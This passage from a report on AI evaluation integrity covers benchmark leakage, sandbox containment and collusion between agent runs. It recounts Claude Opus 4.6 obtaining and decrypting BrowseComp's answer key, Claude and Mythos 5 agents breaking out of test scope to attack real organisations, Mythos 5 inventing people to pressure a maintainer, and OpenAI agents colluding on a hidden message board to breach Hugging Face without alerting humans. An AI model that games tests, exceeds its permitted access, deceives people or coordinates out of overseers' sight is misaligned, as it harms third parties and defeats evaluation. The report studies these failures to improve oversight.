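The formula also explains why search barely raised the score of Google's Gemini Deep Research on MedQA, another medical benchmark. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 questions and found that it had visited pages containing both the question and the answer in 60 cases. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. An agent that already gets 97% right can gain at most three percentage points from leaks, and the formula predicts a score of 98.8%. Leaks inflate scores most on difficult benchmarks, which are also the most useful for comparing the strongest models.

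### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find hard-to-locate information on the web. It has 1,266 questions, and its answers are public only in encrypted form. Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmark in early 2026, both as a single agent and as a team in which one agent assigned research to others. Anthropic corrected the results in March after improving its method of detecting cheating.

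Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists 11 questions that the agents in the team version solved in unintended ways. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes the two most striking cases. After long, fruitless searches, the model inferred that the question came from a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the answer key. In one case it checked the answer with an ordinary search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions without success. In four cases, it abandoned its research to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer.

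Anthropic had set no limits on where the model could search, so the model broke no stated rule. Anthropic does not regard the model's behaviour as a security failure. The model still cheated by CAISI's definition, because copying from an answer key shows nothing about an agent's ability to find obscure facts through research.

The leaks had little effect on the score. When Anthropic blocked them and reran the 11 questions, the agents solved eight, which lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. As the formula would suggest, the leaks made more difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is weaker on this benchmark. Anthropic flagged 11 of its answers too, but Sonnet solved only five of those questions without the leaks.

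A team of Opus agents reached unintended solutions on 11 questions (0.87%), compared with three (0.24%) for a single agent. A team may run more searches and so have more chances to find a leak. But the counts are too small to support much of a conclusion, and Sonnet 4.6 showed little difference, with 11 flagged answers for the team and nine for the single agent.

### Blocklists, encryption and marker strings

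A blocklist keeps named sites out of an agent's search results. It takes little effort and lets the benchmark stay public, but it covers only known leaks. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores only modestly, far less than turning off search, and warned that papers, blogs and mirror sites may also hold test material. Long blocklists also keep agents from material they may properly use, such as software documentation, because the sites that host it also host benchmark copies.

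An evaluator can instead restrict the agent to a few trusted sources, but these may also contain the answers. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated medical sources instead of the general web. It retrieved leaked answers for none of 100 MedQA questions, but for 78% of PubMedQA questions, because PubMedQA's creators based them on articles in PubMed, a medical research database that Valyu searches.

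For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic combined a blocklist with a check after the test. A second model read every transcript for signs that Opus 4.6 had found discussions of the exam or its questions, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. A better version of this check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Turning off the internet would prevent such leaks, but it would also make it impossible to test web research.

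Encrypting the answers keeps them out of ordinary search results and makes developers less likely to collect them for training by accident. It is weak protection against an agent that is looking for them, because everyone who runs a public benchmark needs the means to decrypt its answers, and these may be available to the agent as well.

A marker string, often called a canary, is distinctive text that benchmark creators put in their files so that AI developers can recognise them and leave them out of training data. This works only if developers filter for the marker and everyone who republishes the files keeps it. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the markers removed. A marker also doesn't stop an agent from reading a page during a test unless the search tool filters for it.

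Both benchmarks had also been available on Hugging Face only to approved users. Some of those users, or people who got the files from them, then posted unrestricted copies. Han and colleagues asked for several of the copies to be taken down or restricted, but that doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. All these measures are worth having because they reduce accidental leaks with little effort, but none of them can make a published answer secret again.

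### Private sets and fresh questions

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by never publishing the questions. But the company that owns a private set controls the questions, the scoring and access, and outsiders have to trust that all three are sound. Wohnig and colleagues object that this makes scientific progress depend on opaque processes and on the owner's continued interest and funding. Errors can also last longer in a private set, because its owner may not publish the kind of transcripts from which CAISI learned that its SWE-bench set-up was unusual.

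Private question sets also become less secret with use. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the evaluator must send the developer the questions, and Wohnig and colleagues warn that these may then end up in the training data for the developer's next model.

Another approach is to write questions about events too recent for a model to have learned about in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) contains 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before its authors built it. They drew on databases of news, films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software flaws, and left out widely reported events, which models can absorb quickly through later training. Three people tried to answer each question using only web search, and the authors discarded any question that at least one person answered within 30 minutes.

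*LiveBrowseComp* aims to separate searching from remembering. On the original BrowseComp, one model answered 44.5% of the questions without a search tool, given four attempts at each. This isn't cheating, and the model may simply know a lot rather than have seen the benchmark. But BrowseComp is supposed to measure skill at searching, and a model that already suspects the answer only has to confirm it. On *LiveBrowseComp*, every model scored below 2% without search.

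With search, the 11 models scored between 28% and 43% on the new benchmark, 14 to 36 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp. Their ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 had the highest BrowseComp score of the seven open-source models but came third among them on the new questions, while DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to second. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions are probably not just harder, at least for people. However, the drop can't show how much of the earlier scores came from leaks, because the new questions remove the benefit of both legitimate knowledge and leaked answers.

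Questions like these go out of date quickly. The benchmark is on Hugging Face, and the paper includes two of its questions with their answers. Later models can learn the facts in training, and agents with search may find the dataset, just as they found copies of Humanity's Last Exam. Writing new questions delays the problem, but evaluators have to keep doing it, which is expensive when several people need to check each question.

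### A proctored exam for AI models

Wohnig and colleagues propose a permanent exam system that would keep its questions secret until the test and renew them regularly. Every model would take the test in the same sealed and monitored environment. After each round, the organisers would publish a fixed share of the questions and never use them again for new scores. Researchers could still use the published questions for practice, to diagnose errors and try out ideas.

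The proposal tries to answer the objection that nobody can check a secret test. A test's creator would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the questions and the scoring program that can later show whether anyone has changed them. Reviewers would see small random samples of the test while it was still in use. After it was retired, anyone could examine the questions, the models' answers and the scores. An exam board with members from several institutions would oversee the process. The authors suggest that NIST or another neutral body could run the service, funded by submission fees and public money.

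Delayed publication seems to be the best available compromise between secrecy and outside scrutiny, but outsiders may not learn that a question is faulty, or favours one developer, until the score has already influenced a purchase or a decision to release a model. Publishing transcripts while a test is still in use would reveal errors sooner, but the transcripts contain the questions and often the answers. Han and colleagues released their complete logs so that others could audit them, while warning that shared logs can spread benchmark data further. One option is to let a few independent auditors see everything immediately and publish it for everyone else later.

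PeerBench, Wohnig and colleagues' prototype of such a system, is still some way from their ideal. They think the fairest score would come from questions written before a model's release, given to all models at the same time and then discarded. PeerBench prioritizes testing new models as soon as they arrive, so a developer's newest model may face questions that an earlier model from the same developer has already received. It also reaches models through connections that their developers operate, which lets the developers see the questions. Running the models in a sealed environment under the examiner's control would prevent this. Wohnig and colleagues mention that developers could submit models in containers, which would help, though companies may be reluctant to let their most valuable models leave their own computers.

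Regularly replacing questions also makes it harder to compare scores over time. If one model scores 60% in March and another scores 65% on different questions in September, the second model may be better or its questions may be easier. Wohnig and colleagues propose statistical adjustments to put different rounds on one scale, but they acknowledge that testing each group of models together weakens comparisons between groups. Repeating some questions in both rounds would provide a common basis for the adjustment, but those questions would have had the most time to leak. Evaluators could avoid reusing questions by running the older model on the new ones, provided its developer still offers it and it still runs as it did in March.

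## Closing off the test environment

Keeping the questions secret does not stop candidates from getting help during the exam, so examiners also control the room. Staff in an exam hall collect phones and notes at the door, space the desks apart and watch who comes and goes. They cannot keep out what candidates have memorised, and they have to allow toilet breaks, which are a notorious weak point.

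A lockdown browser does a similar job on the candidate's own computer. It fills the screen with the exam and blocks other windows, copying, printing and messaging until the candidate submits. It has to keep one connection open, to the exam server, to receive questions and send answers. It also controls only that computer, so a candidate at home can still read notes from a phone, and examiners often add a webcam for this reason.

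An agent ought to be much easier to isolate than a student sitting an exam, because everything it reads during a run comes through the harness. But it needs tools, a supply of software and sometimes a network, which make isolation harder. The sandbox has to keep outside help out and, in tests of hacking agents, also has to stop the agent from breaking into other systems.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

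The strictest arrangement is no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this the default for outside organisations that test its unreleased models on cyberattack tasks with reduced safeguards. As with the lockdown browser, one connection has to stay open, because the model normally runs on its developer's computers. Anthropic asks testers to block all other outside traffic and to keep the access keys for that connection out of the sandbox. An agent with the keys could perhaps use them to consult a second model.

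A looser option is to allow a list of approved destinations and block everything else, as CAISI does for its security tasks. This is safer than a blocklist because it also blocks sites nobody thought of. But an approved site may hold the answers, as PubMed did for the benchmark built from its articles. And if a site lets visitors post, an agent can use it to send information out. The evaluator therefore has to decide both which destinations the agent may visit and what it may do at each one.

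Agents often need the internet only to install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code. Storing a local copy of the packages inside the sandbox removes that need, but the copy's date matters. In CAISI's SWE-bench Verified runs, a copy frozen before the fixes came out would have given o3 the packages without the answers. Somebody has to build and maintain the copy, though, and if a package is missing, the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

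The evaluator also has to separate the agent from the grader and from other runs. The grader can run on a different machine after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't read the answer key or edit the scoring program. To separate runs, the evaluator starts each one from a fresh copy of the environment and deletes that copy afterwards. Otherwise, a file left behind by one agent can help the next one cheat.

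### The argument for isolation

Put as an argument, the case for sealing the sandbox is:

1. Outside help has to reach the agent through some channel.
2. The evaluator can list every channel.
3. The evaluator can close each one without changing what the test measures.
4. So isolation secures the score.

Closing off the test environment prevents outside help almost by definition, but a lot depends on what counts as outside. An agent that memorised a walkthrough in training already has help when the test begins. Cutting off the internet would not have removed the Cybench flag that someone left in a configuration file. An agent can also game the grader without any help.

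So the conclusion is too broad, even if all three premises hold. Isolation can show only that no help arrived from outside during the run, though searching the transcripts can't guarantee even that.

### Connections nobody had listed

Events in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on the second premise. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face. They got out through a previously unknown software flaw, which no evaluator could have listed. The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Its findings are more relevant to most evaluators because its models did not have to break through anything.

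Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model reached the internet and then broke into a real organisation's systems. Each incident began with a capture-the-flag task in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

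The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Neither company noticed until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. It managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this figure counts only break-ins. It leaves out any run in which the agent had internet access and did no harm with it. The figure was also too low. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access missed by its first search, which had started from an incomplete list. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

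Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The four incidents spanned seven runs, and the first incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

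The incidents show how easily a list of channels can be wrong. In two of the four, the agent escaped through the practice machines it was supposed to attack. An evaluator who tested only the agent's own machine might have missed this route. Channels between runs were also easy to miss. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, and the model found accounts in the company's systems that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. Although each run had its own sandbox, one run could leave traces in the company's web application that another could find.

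All four incidents arose in environments built by one partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lies in the "evaluation supply chain". A test with two owners does have more room for misunderstanding, but in-house sandboxes have gaps too. Anthropic reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach something outside. It did find several set-up errors that models had used, though none led to harm beyond the sandbox.

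Information can also leak in unexpected ways. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform and took steps to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. It is worth listing and testing the obvious channels, but an evaluator can never be sure the list is complete.

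### Whether an agent will stop by itself

If a connection stays open by mistake, the last safeguard is the agent's own behaviour. The three models in Anthropic's July disclosure acted differently once signs appeared that their targets were real. Anthropic later replayed parts of the transcripts, sometimes with edits, to test how robust those differences were.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | Response to signs that the target was real | What the replays showed |
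|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Recognised that the company was real and carried on | More evidence that the company was real made no difference; signs that the attack was unauthorised did |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | Only an unambiguous statement stopped the original plan |
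| Internal research model (one run) | Broke into systems near its target on the network | Recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped in only 5.5% of replays |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that everything around them was simulated. It also noted, with some caution, that only the newest of the three models stopped. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the first point and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements.

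In an experiment with the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time and out of context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. At about 1% of its steps during the run, the model had clearly stated in its written reasoning that the system was real. It could evidently recognise evidence of a real system, but had interpreted it differently while it had a task to finish.

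Anthropic also added evidence that the internet was real and reran the model from the moment before it committed to publishing the package. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often as before, in about 45%. When one added line stated that the host was on the public internet, the model always dropped its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one.

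The research model rarely repeated its good conduct. When Anthropic restarted it from the point where it had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only about one replay in 18. Over a long run, many small chances to stop might add up to a large one, but only if the model decides afresh each time, and Anthropic doesn't know whether it does.

These experiments are better evidence than three uncontrolled incidents, but each replay begins with a transcript already full of questionable actions, which may push the model towards more of them. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify the results. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is real progress, but 30% is still much too high for an evaluator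 to leave a connection unchecked and trust the model not to use it.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, whose models and tests were at fault. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a separate piece of work. It is based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report of August, so it is not an independent check on the incidents.

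### Open access on purpose

The third premise is that an evaluator can close every channel for outside help without changing what the test measures. AISI's incident is relevant to it because AISI deliberately left the internet connection open.

AISI's *Incident Report* gives two reasons for allowing internet access: AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and the agents needed to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattack, as its tests usually required. The exercise compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) and involved seven models and 122 runs.

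Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

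Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes the actions to nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs. These counts don't give stable rates of misbehaviour, because most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and used what earlier ones had left on a public site.

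AISI does not call this a sandbox escape, because the agents used a connection they had permission to use. The virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break out of them. The distinction matters because an escape calls for a stronger barrier, whereas here there was no barrier on the connection the agents used. But a sandbox can work exactly as configured and still let an agent reach people outside the test, for whom the distinction is little comfort.

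Besides the open connection, an error in the task prompt contributed in a number of runs by leading the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more inventive and less acceptable methods, but some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI had also not told the agents to stay off the open internet or leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions.

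AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs in progress, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it could resume most of its testing. Under the plan in its incident report, staff have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and check that the intended route to a solution works. AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts from past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

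AISI's first reason for the connection, that agents need tools, is the weaker of the two, because a local copy or an approved list can supply the tools with little loss. The comparison with a human attacker is harder to preserve without a connection. Real attackers read documentation, look up known flaws and search for information about their targets, and an agent that can do none of this may look less dangerous than it is. The third premise therefore holds for most coding tasks, provided the local copies are good, but fails when the test is meant to measure how much damage someone could do with the agent's help.

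### Realism and containment

The case for open access in some tests is strong, because a dangerous model released because it passed a sealed test could hurt many more people than any one open test could.

The summer's incidents show that lax security can also harm people who never agreed to take part in a test. In a school exam, it is unfair to the other candidates, but in AISI's test, it meant that an open-source maintainer had to fend off a persistent and dishonest stranger. After that incident, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

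Sealing the environment can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. AISI describes evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently. A bare sandbox with a few fake machines makes this more likely, and one remedy is a more realistic simulation. AISI built a simulated workplace in which the model acts as a coding agent inside an AI company. Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that none of the models they tested could reliably tell its transcripts from real ones. At least for office work of that kind, a test can be realistic without any outside connection, though simulating the whole internet would be much harder.

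Better imitations also give a model some excuse for mistaking a real company for part of the exercise, since cyber exercises commonly include realistic companies, websites and staff. Mythos 5 was an extreme case. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in simulation and found that the model again called targets simulated for invalid reasons. It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results.

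Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. That seems right, and it strengthens the case for closed tests, because an evaluator can learn something about a model's conduct without exposing anyone to it. The evidence is still indirect, since the model is correct when it says it is in a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about how far its own simulated results apply to the real world.

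The sensible default is to keep the environment closed and require the evaluator to justify each opening. Ranking models by skill rarely requires the open internet, as long as every model gets the same tools, but estimating the worst a model could do sometimes requires it. In that case, the evaluator could run most of the test on a closed network, add a few open runs that someone watches and can stop, and publish the two sets of results separately. Anthropic now allows for such exceptions if it and the tester can establish that they would reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

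### Checks before a test

Most of the failures at Anthropic and AISI were ordinary ones that somebody could have found in advance. The following checks draw on the incidents and on the practices that Anthropic now asks of outside testers:

1. Agree in writing which organisation sets up the network and which one checks it. Anthropic and Irregular each had a chance to notice the open connection, and neither did.
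2. Try to reach the internet from every machine in the exercise, including the practice targets. Repeat this before each evaluation, because a set-up that was sealed last month may not be sealed now.
3. Search the environment for flags, answer keys and anything left over from earlier runs.
4. Solve the task by the intended route, in the same environment the agent will use, and make sure that the target stays available for the longest possible run.
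5. Look up every invented company name and web address to see whether it belongs to someone.
6. Give the agent a way to abandon the task, and test that it works.
7. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to get out, under close human supervision and with no internet access. It should have instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

The fourth check would have prevented a lot of trouble. Anthropic's research model searched for other targets after an automatic timer shut down its own target, which was set to run for only 24 hours. The runs in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

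The sixth check has an equivalent in exam halls, where a candidate whose computer crashes can raise a hand. In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but an error in the harness made the command fail. It tried seven more times before the run ended, and in between it broke into a third party's systems. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When replayed from about the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four steps every time.

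Australian government guidance published in November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, adds precautions in case the checks miss something. It recommends that testers give agents limited permissions, use credentials that expire quickly and are easy to revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) puts the same principle more strongly, saying that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

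The seventh check is the only one with much chance of finding a flaw that nobody has listed, but it works only if the model is capable enough to find the flaw and cooperative enough to report it. A newer model may find flaws that last year's model missed, so evaluators need to repeat the check with each new model.

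## Collusion between test-takers

A sandbox with no internet access may still have a connection to a neighbouring sandbox. In exams, collusion means working with other candidates beyond what the rules permit, for instance by whispering an answer, passing a note or letting a neighbour copy. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) sets rules for UK exam boards. Its *Suspected Malpractice Policies and Procedures* (2025) requires anyone who receives confidential exam material to report it to staff immediately, so even a candidate who never asked for help can be at fault.

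Agents collude when they exchange help without permission across runs that the evaluator meant to score separately. If the evaluator scores a group of agents as a team, as Anthropic did in one version of its BrowseComp test, the agents may help each other freely and the score describes the team. Similarly, when one agent delegates parts of a task to sub-agents and combines their work, the sub-agents belong to a single run and share a single score. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident described below that it trains its models to delegate in this way, using a collaboration tool it provides.

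Impersonation means taking a test in someone else's name. Cambridge English, which runs language exams, lists it separately from copying and collusion among its examples of malpractice. The closest equivalent for agents would be a run that the evaluator records under one model's name although another model did the work. Colluding agents take their own tests, but each agent's score partly reflects the others' work.

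Collusion between runs of the same model can undermine an evaluation, even though the runs all have the same ability. Evaluators usually want to know what one run can achieve with a fixed budget of time and computing power, and they can't learn this from a run that draws on twenty budgets. This differs from the problem with students who share answers, whose grades may hide differences in ability and lead an employer to hire the wrong one. An evaluator who is interested in what twenty agents can do together should test them as a team.

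### How examiners prevent and detect copying

Besides spacing out the desks, examiners can give neighbours different forms of the exam, with the questions reordered or replaced. Copied answers will then mostly be wrong, and a run of answers that would have been right on the neighbour's form is good evidence of copying. Examiners also have to keep apart candidates who take the same paper at different times. JCQ expects schools to make sure that candidates with clashing exams cannot pass on or receive information about the questions.

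Evaluators can give each run its own machine and accounts, which is like spacing out the desks, and a different flag, which is like handing out several versions of the exam. If one run submits another run's flag, the evaluator knows that the two had contact or a common source. But evaluators can't use the flags to detect agents that share a method of solving the task.

Statistical detection looks for pairs of candidates who gave the same answers suspiciously often. But two good candidates will agree on most questions because both are right. Wollack's omega, an index from 1997, allows for this. According to *Wollack 1997 Omega Collusion Index*, a page from the testing company ASC, Wollack adapted it from an index that Frary, Tideman and Watts published in 1977. He improved it by calculating the chance of each match using item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a candidate's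 ability to the probability of each answer.

For a suspected copier and a suspected source, the index is

ω = (M − E) / SD

M is the number of questions on which the two test-takers gave the same answer. For each question, let p be the probability that someone of the copier's ability would choose the source's answer without copying. E, the expected number of matches, is the sum of these probabilities. SD, the standard deviation, is the square root of the sum of p × (1 − p) over the questions.

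Suppose the source got 30 of 40 questions right and 10 wrong. Someone of the copier's ability has an 80% chance of giving each of the 30 right answers and a 20% chance of choosing the same wrong option on each of the other 10. The expected number of matches is 30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 26, and the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.16) ≈ 2.53. If the two candidates match on 36 questions, omega is 10 / 2.53 ≈ 3.95. An innocent pair would score that high roughly once in 25,000 comparisons.

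Such a value is weaker evidence when an examiner finds it by searching a whole class, because the search compares every pair of students. *Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* applied a related index to 7,403 exam papers from 1,487 students at the University of Porto, where courses had 247 examinees on average. A group of 247 contains 30,381 pairs, so about one innocent pair should reach 3.95 by chance. The study corrected for this statistically by requiring stronger evidence against each pair as the number of pairs grew.

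### Shared errors without contact

Omega assumes that two candidates who had no contact answer independently, given their ability. This assumption holds less well for students who revised from the same faulty notes, and it fails completely for two runs of one model, because they have the same training and misconceptions.

Suppose the two candidates in the example are runs of one model in perfectly sealed sandboxes. The second run misses the same 10 questions as the first, chooses the same wrong option on nine of them, and gets 29 of the other 30 right. The two runs then match on 38 answers, which gives an omega of about 4.7, higher than the suspected copier's.

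Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. As a result, a majority vote among 15 models got only 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions.

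*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. In one set of test results, two related versions of Meta's Llama gave the same wrong answer to 97% of those questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87%. An examiner who saw two students agree this often on wrong answers would almost certainly suspect copying. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so this kind of agreement may become more common as models improve.

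*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the correlation about the same.

These studies compared different models. Runs of the same model should usually agree even more, although random variation in output keeps them from being identical. An evaluator could measure how often isolated runs agree and look for agreement above that level. The idea is sound, but if isolated runs already match on 38 of 40 questions, copying could add only two more matches.

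Other similarity measures have the same weakness. One indicator in *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* is the share of identical answers between each examinee and the most similar other candidate. In a batch of runs of one model, nearly every run would closely match another. Capture-the-flag tasks are even less suitable for these measures, because they have no wrong options to compare and every honest success ends with the correct flag.

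Evaluators therefore need direct evidence that agents had contact. They can get it more easily than most examiners can, because messages between agents usually have to pass through systems that the evaluator controls. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had such evidence for weeks before it understood what was happening.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The intrusion at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 grew out of collusion during a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent software with a known flaw, which it must exploit to obtain a flag. The instructions told agents to use only that flaw and said they would fail if they used any other method.

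OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at about the same time and let some work for days. It intended each agent to be isolated from the others. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on a shared message board. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

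About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own. |
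| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, partly with the help of shared information. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | ExploitGym agents take control of an internal service. After an alert, staff trace the activity to the agents and their message board but decide not to stop the run. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic from agents makes the service fail. OpenAI discovers the takeover and rebuilds the service, which erases the messages, then resumes its cyber tests. |
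| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards. |
| 10 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face user accounts. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems leads staff to ExploitGym, and they begin stopping the runs. |
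| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face incident, tells the company and makes a public disclosure. |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI learned of its agents' role a week after the attack ended, while investigating a different intrusion.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some early signs and failed to act on others. The clearest sign came on 27 June, when staff found the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand the significance of the messages in early July. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response. JCQ tries to prevent this kind of failure by requiring the head of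 an exam centre to report almost every suspected case to the exam board immediately, so that the decision doesn't depend on whether one invigilator thinks the matter is serious.

The warnings came from security monitoring, a service failure and staff who happened to notice the messages. None came from the agents' answers or scores. The agents had communicated through an internal service that supplied software packages to their sandboxes. A local package service can therefore connect separate runs if they share it.

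### How the agents worked together

The main message board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some had exactly the same task and formed teams to solve it or cheat on it.

About ten hours after the board started, a newer agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the newer agent began assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages so that others could check the sender.

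Most of the discussion concerned the hardest tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as any other. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited using the intended flaw.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that were running out of budget and pressed them to volunteer, and several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. This would be unusual among students in an exam, who usually risk punishment for little personal gain when they help others. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents taking help without contributing to the shared work.

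The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. A scan of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried. Some wrote that reporting was not part of their task or that they had no way to do it. A student in a JCQ exam has a clear duty to report and a member of staff to tell. Evaluators could reasonably give agents both, although nobody knows whether these agents would then have reported the attack.

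OpenAI thinks the behaviour partly came from training. It found that agents had sometimes communicated through improvised channels during training, even without the official collaboration tool, and that training had reinforced the habit. It thinks the models probably generalised from exercises in which working together was beneficial. A model may not learn to distinguish delegation from collusion if training rewards both.

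### What the agents were looking for

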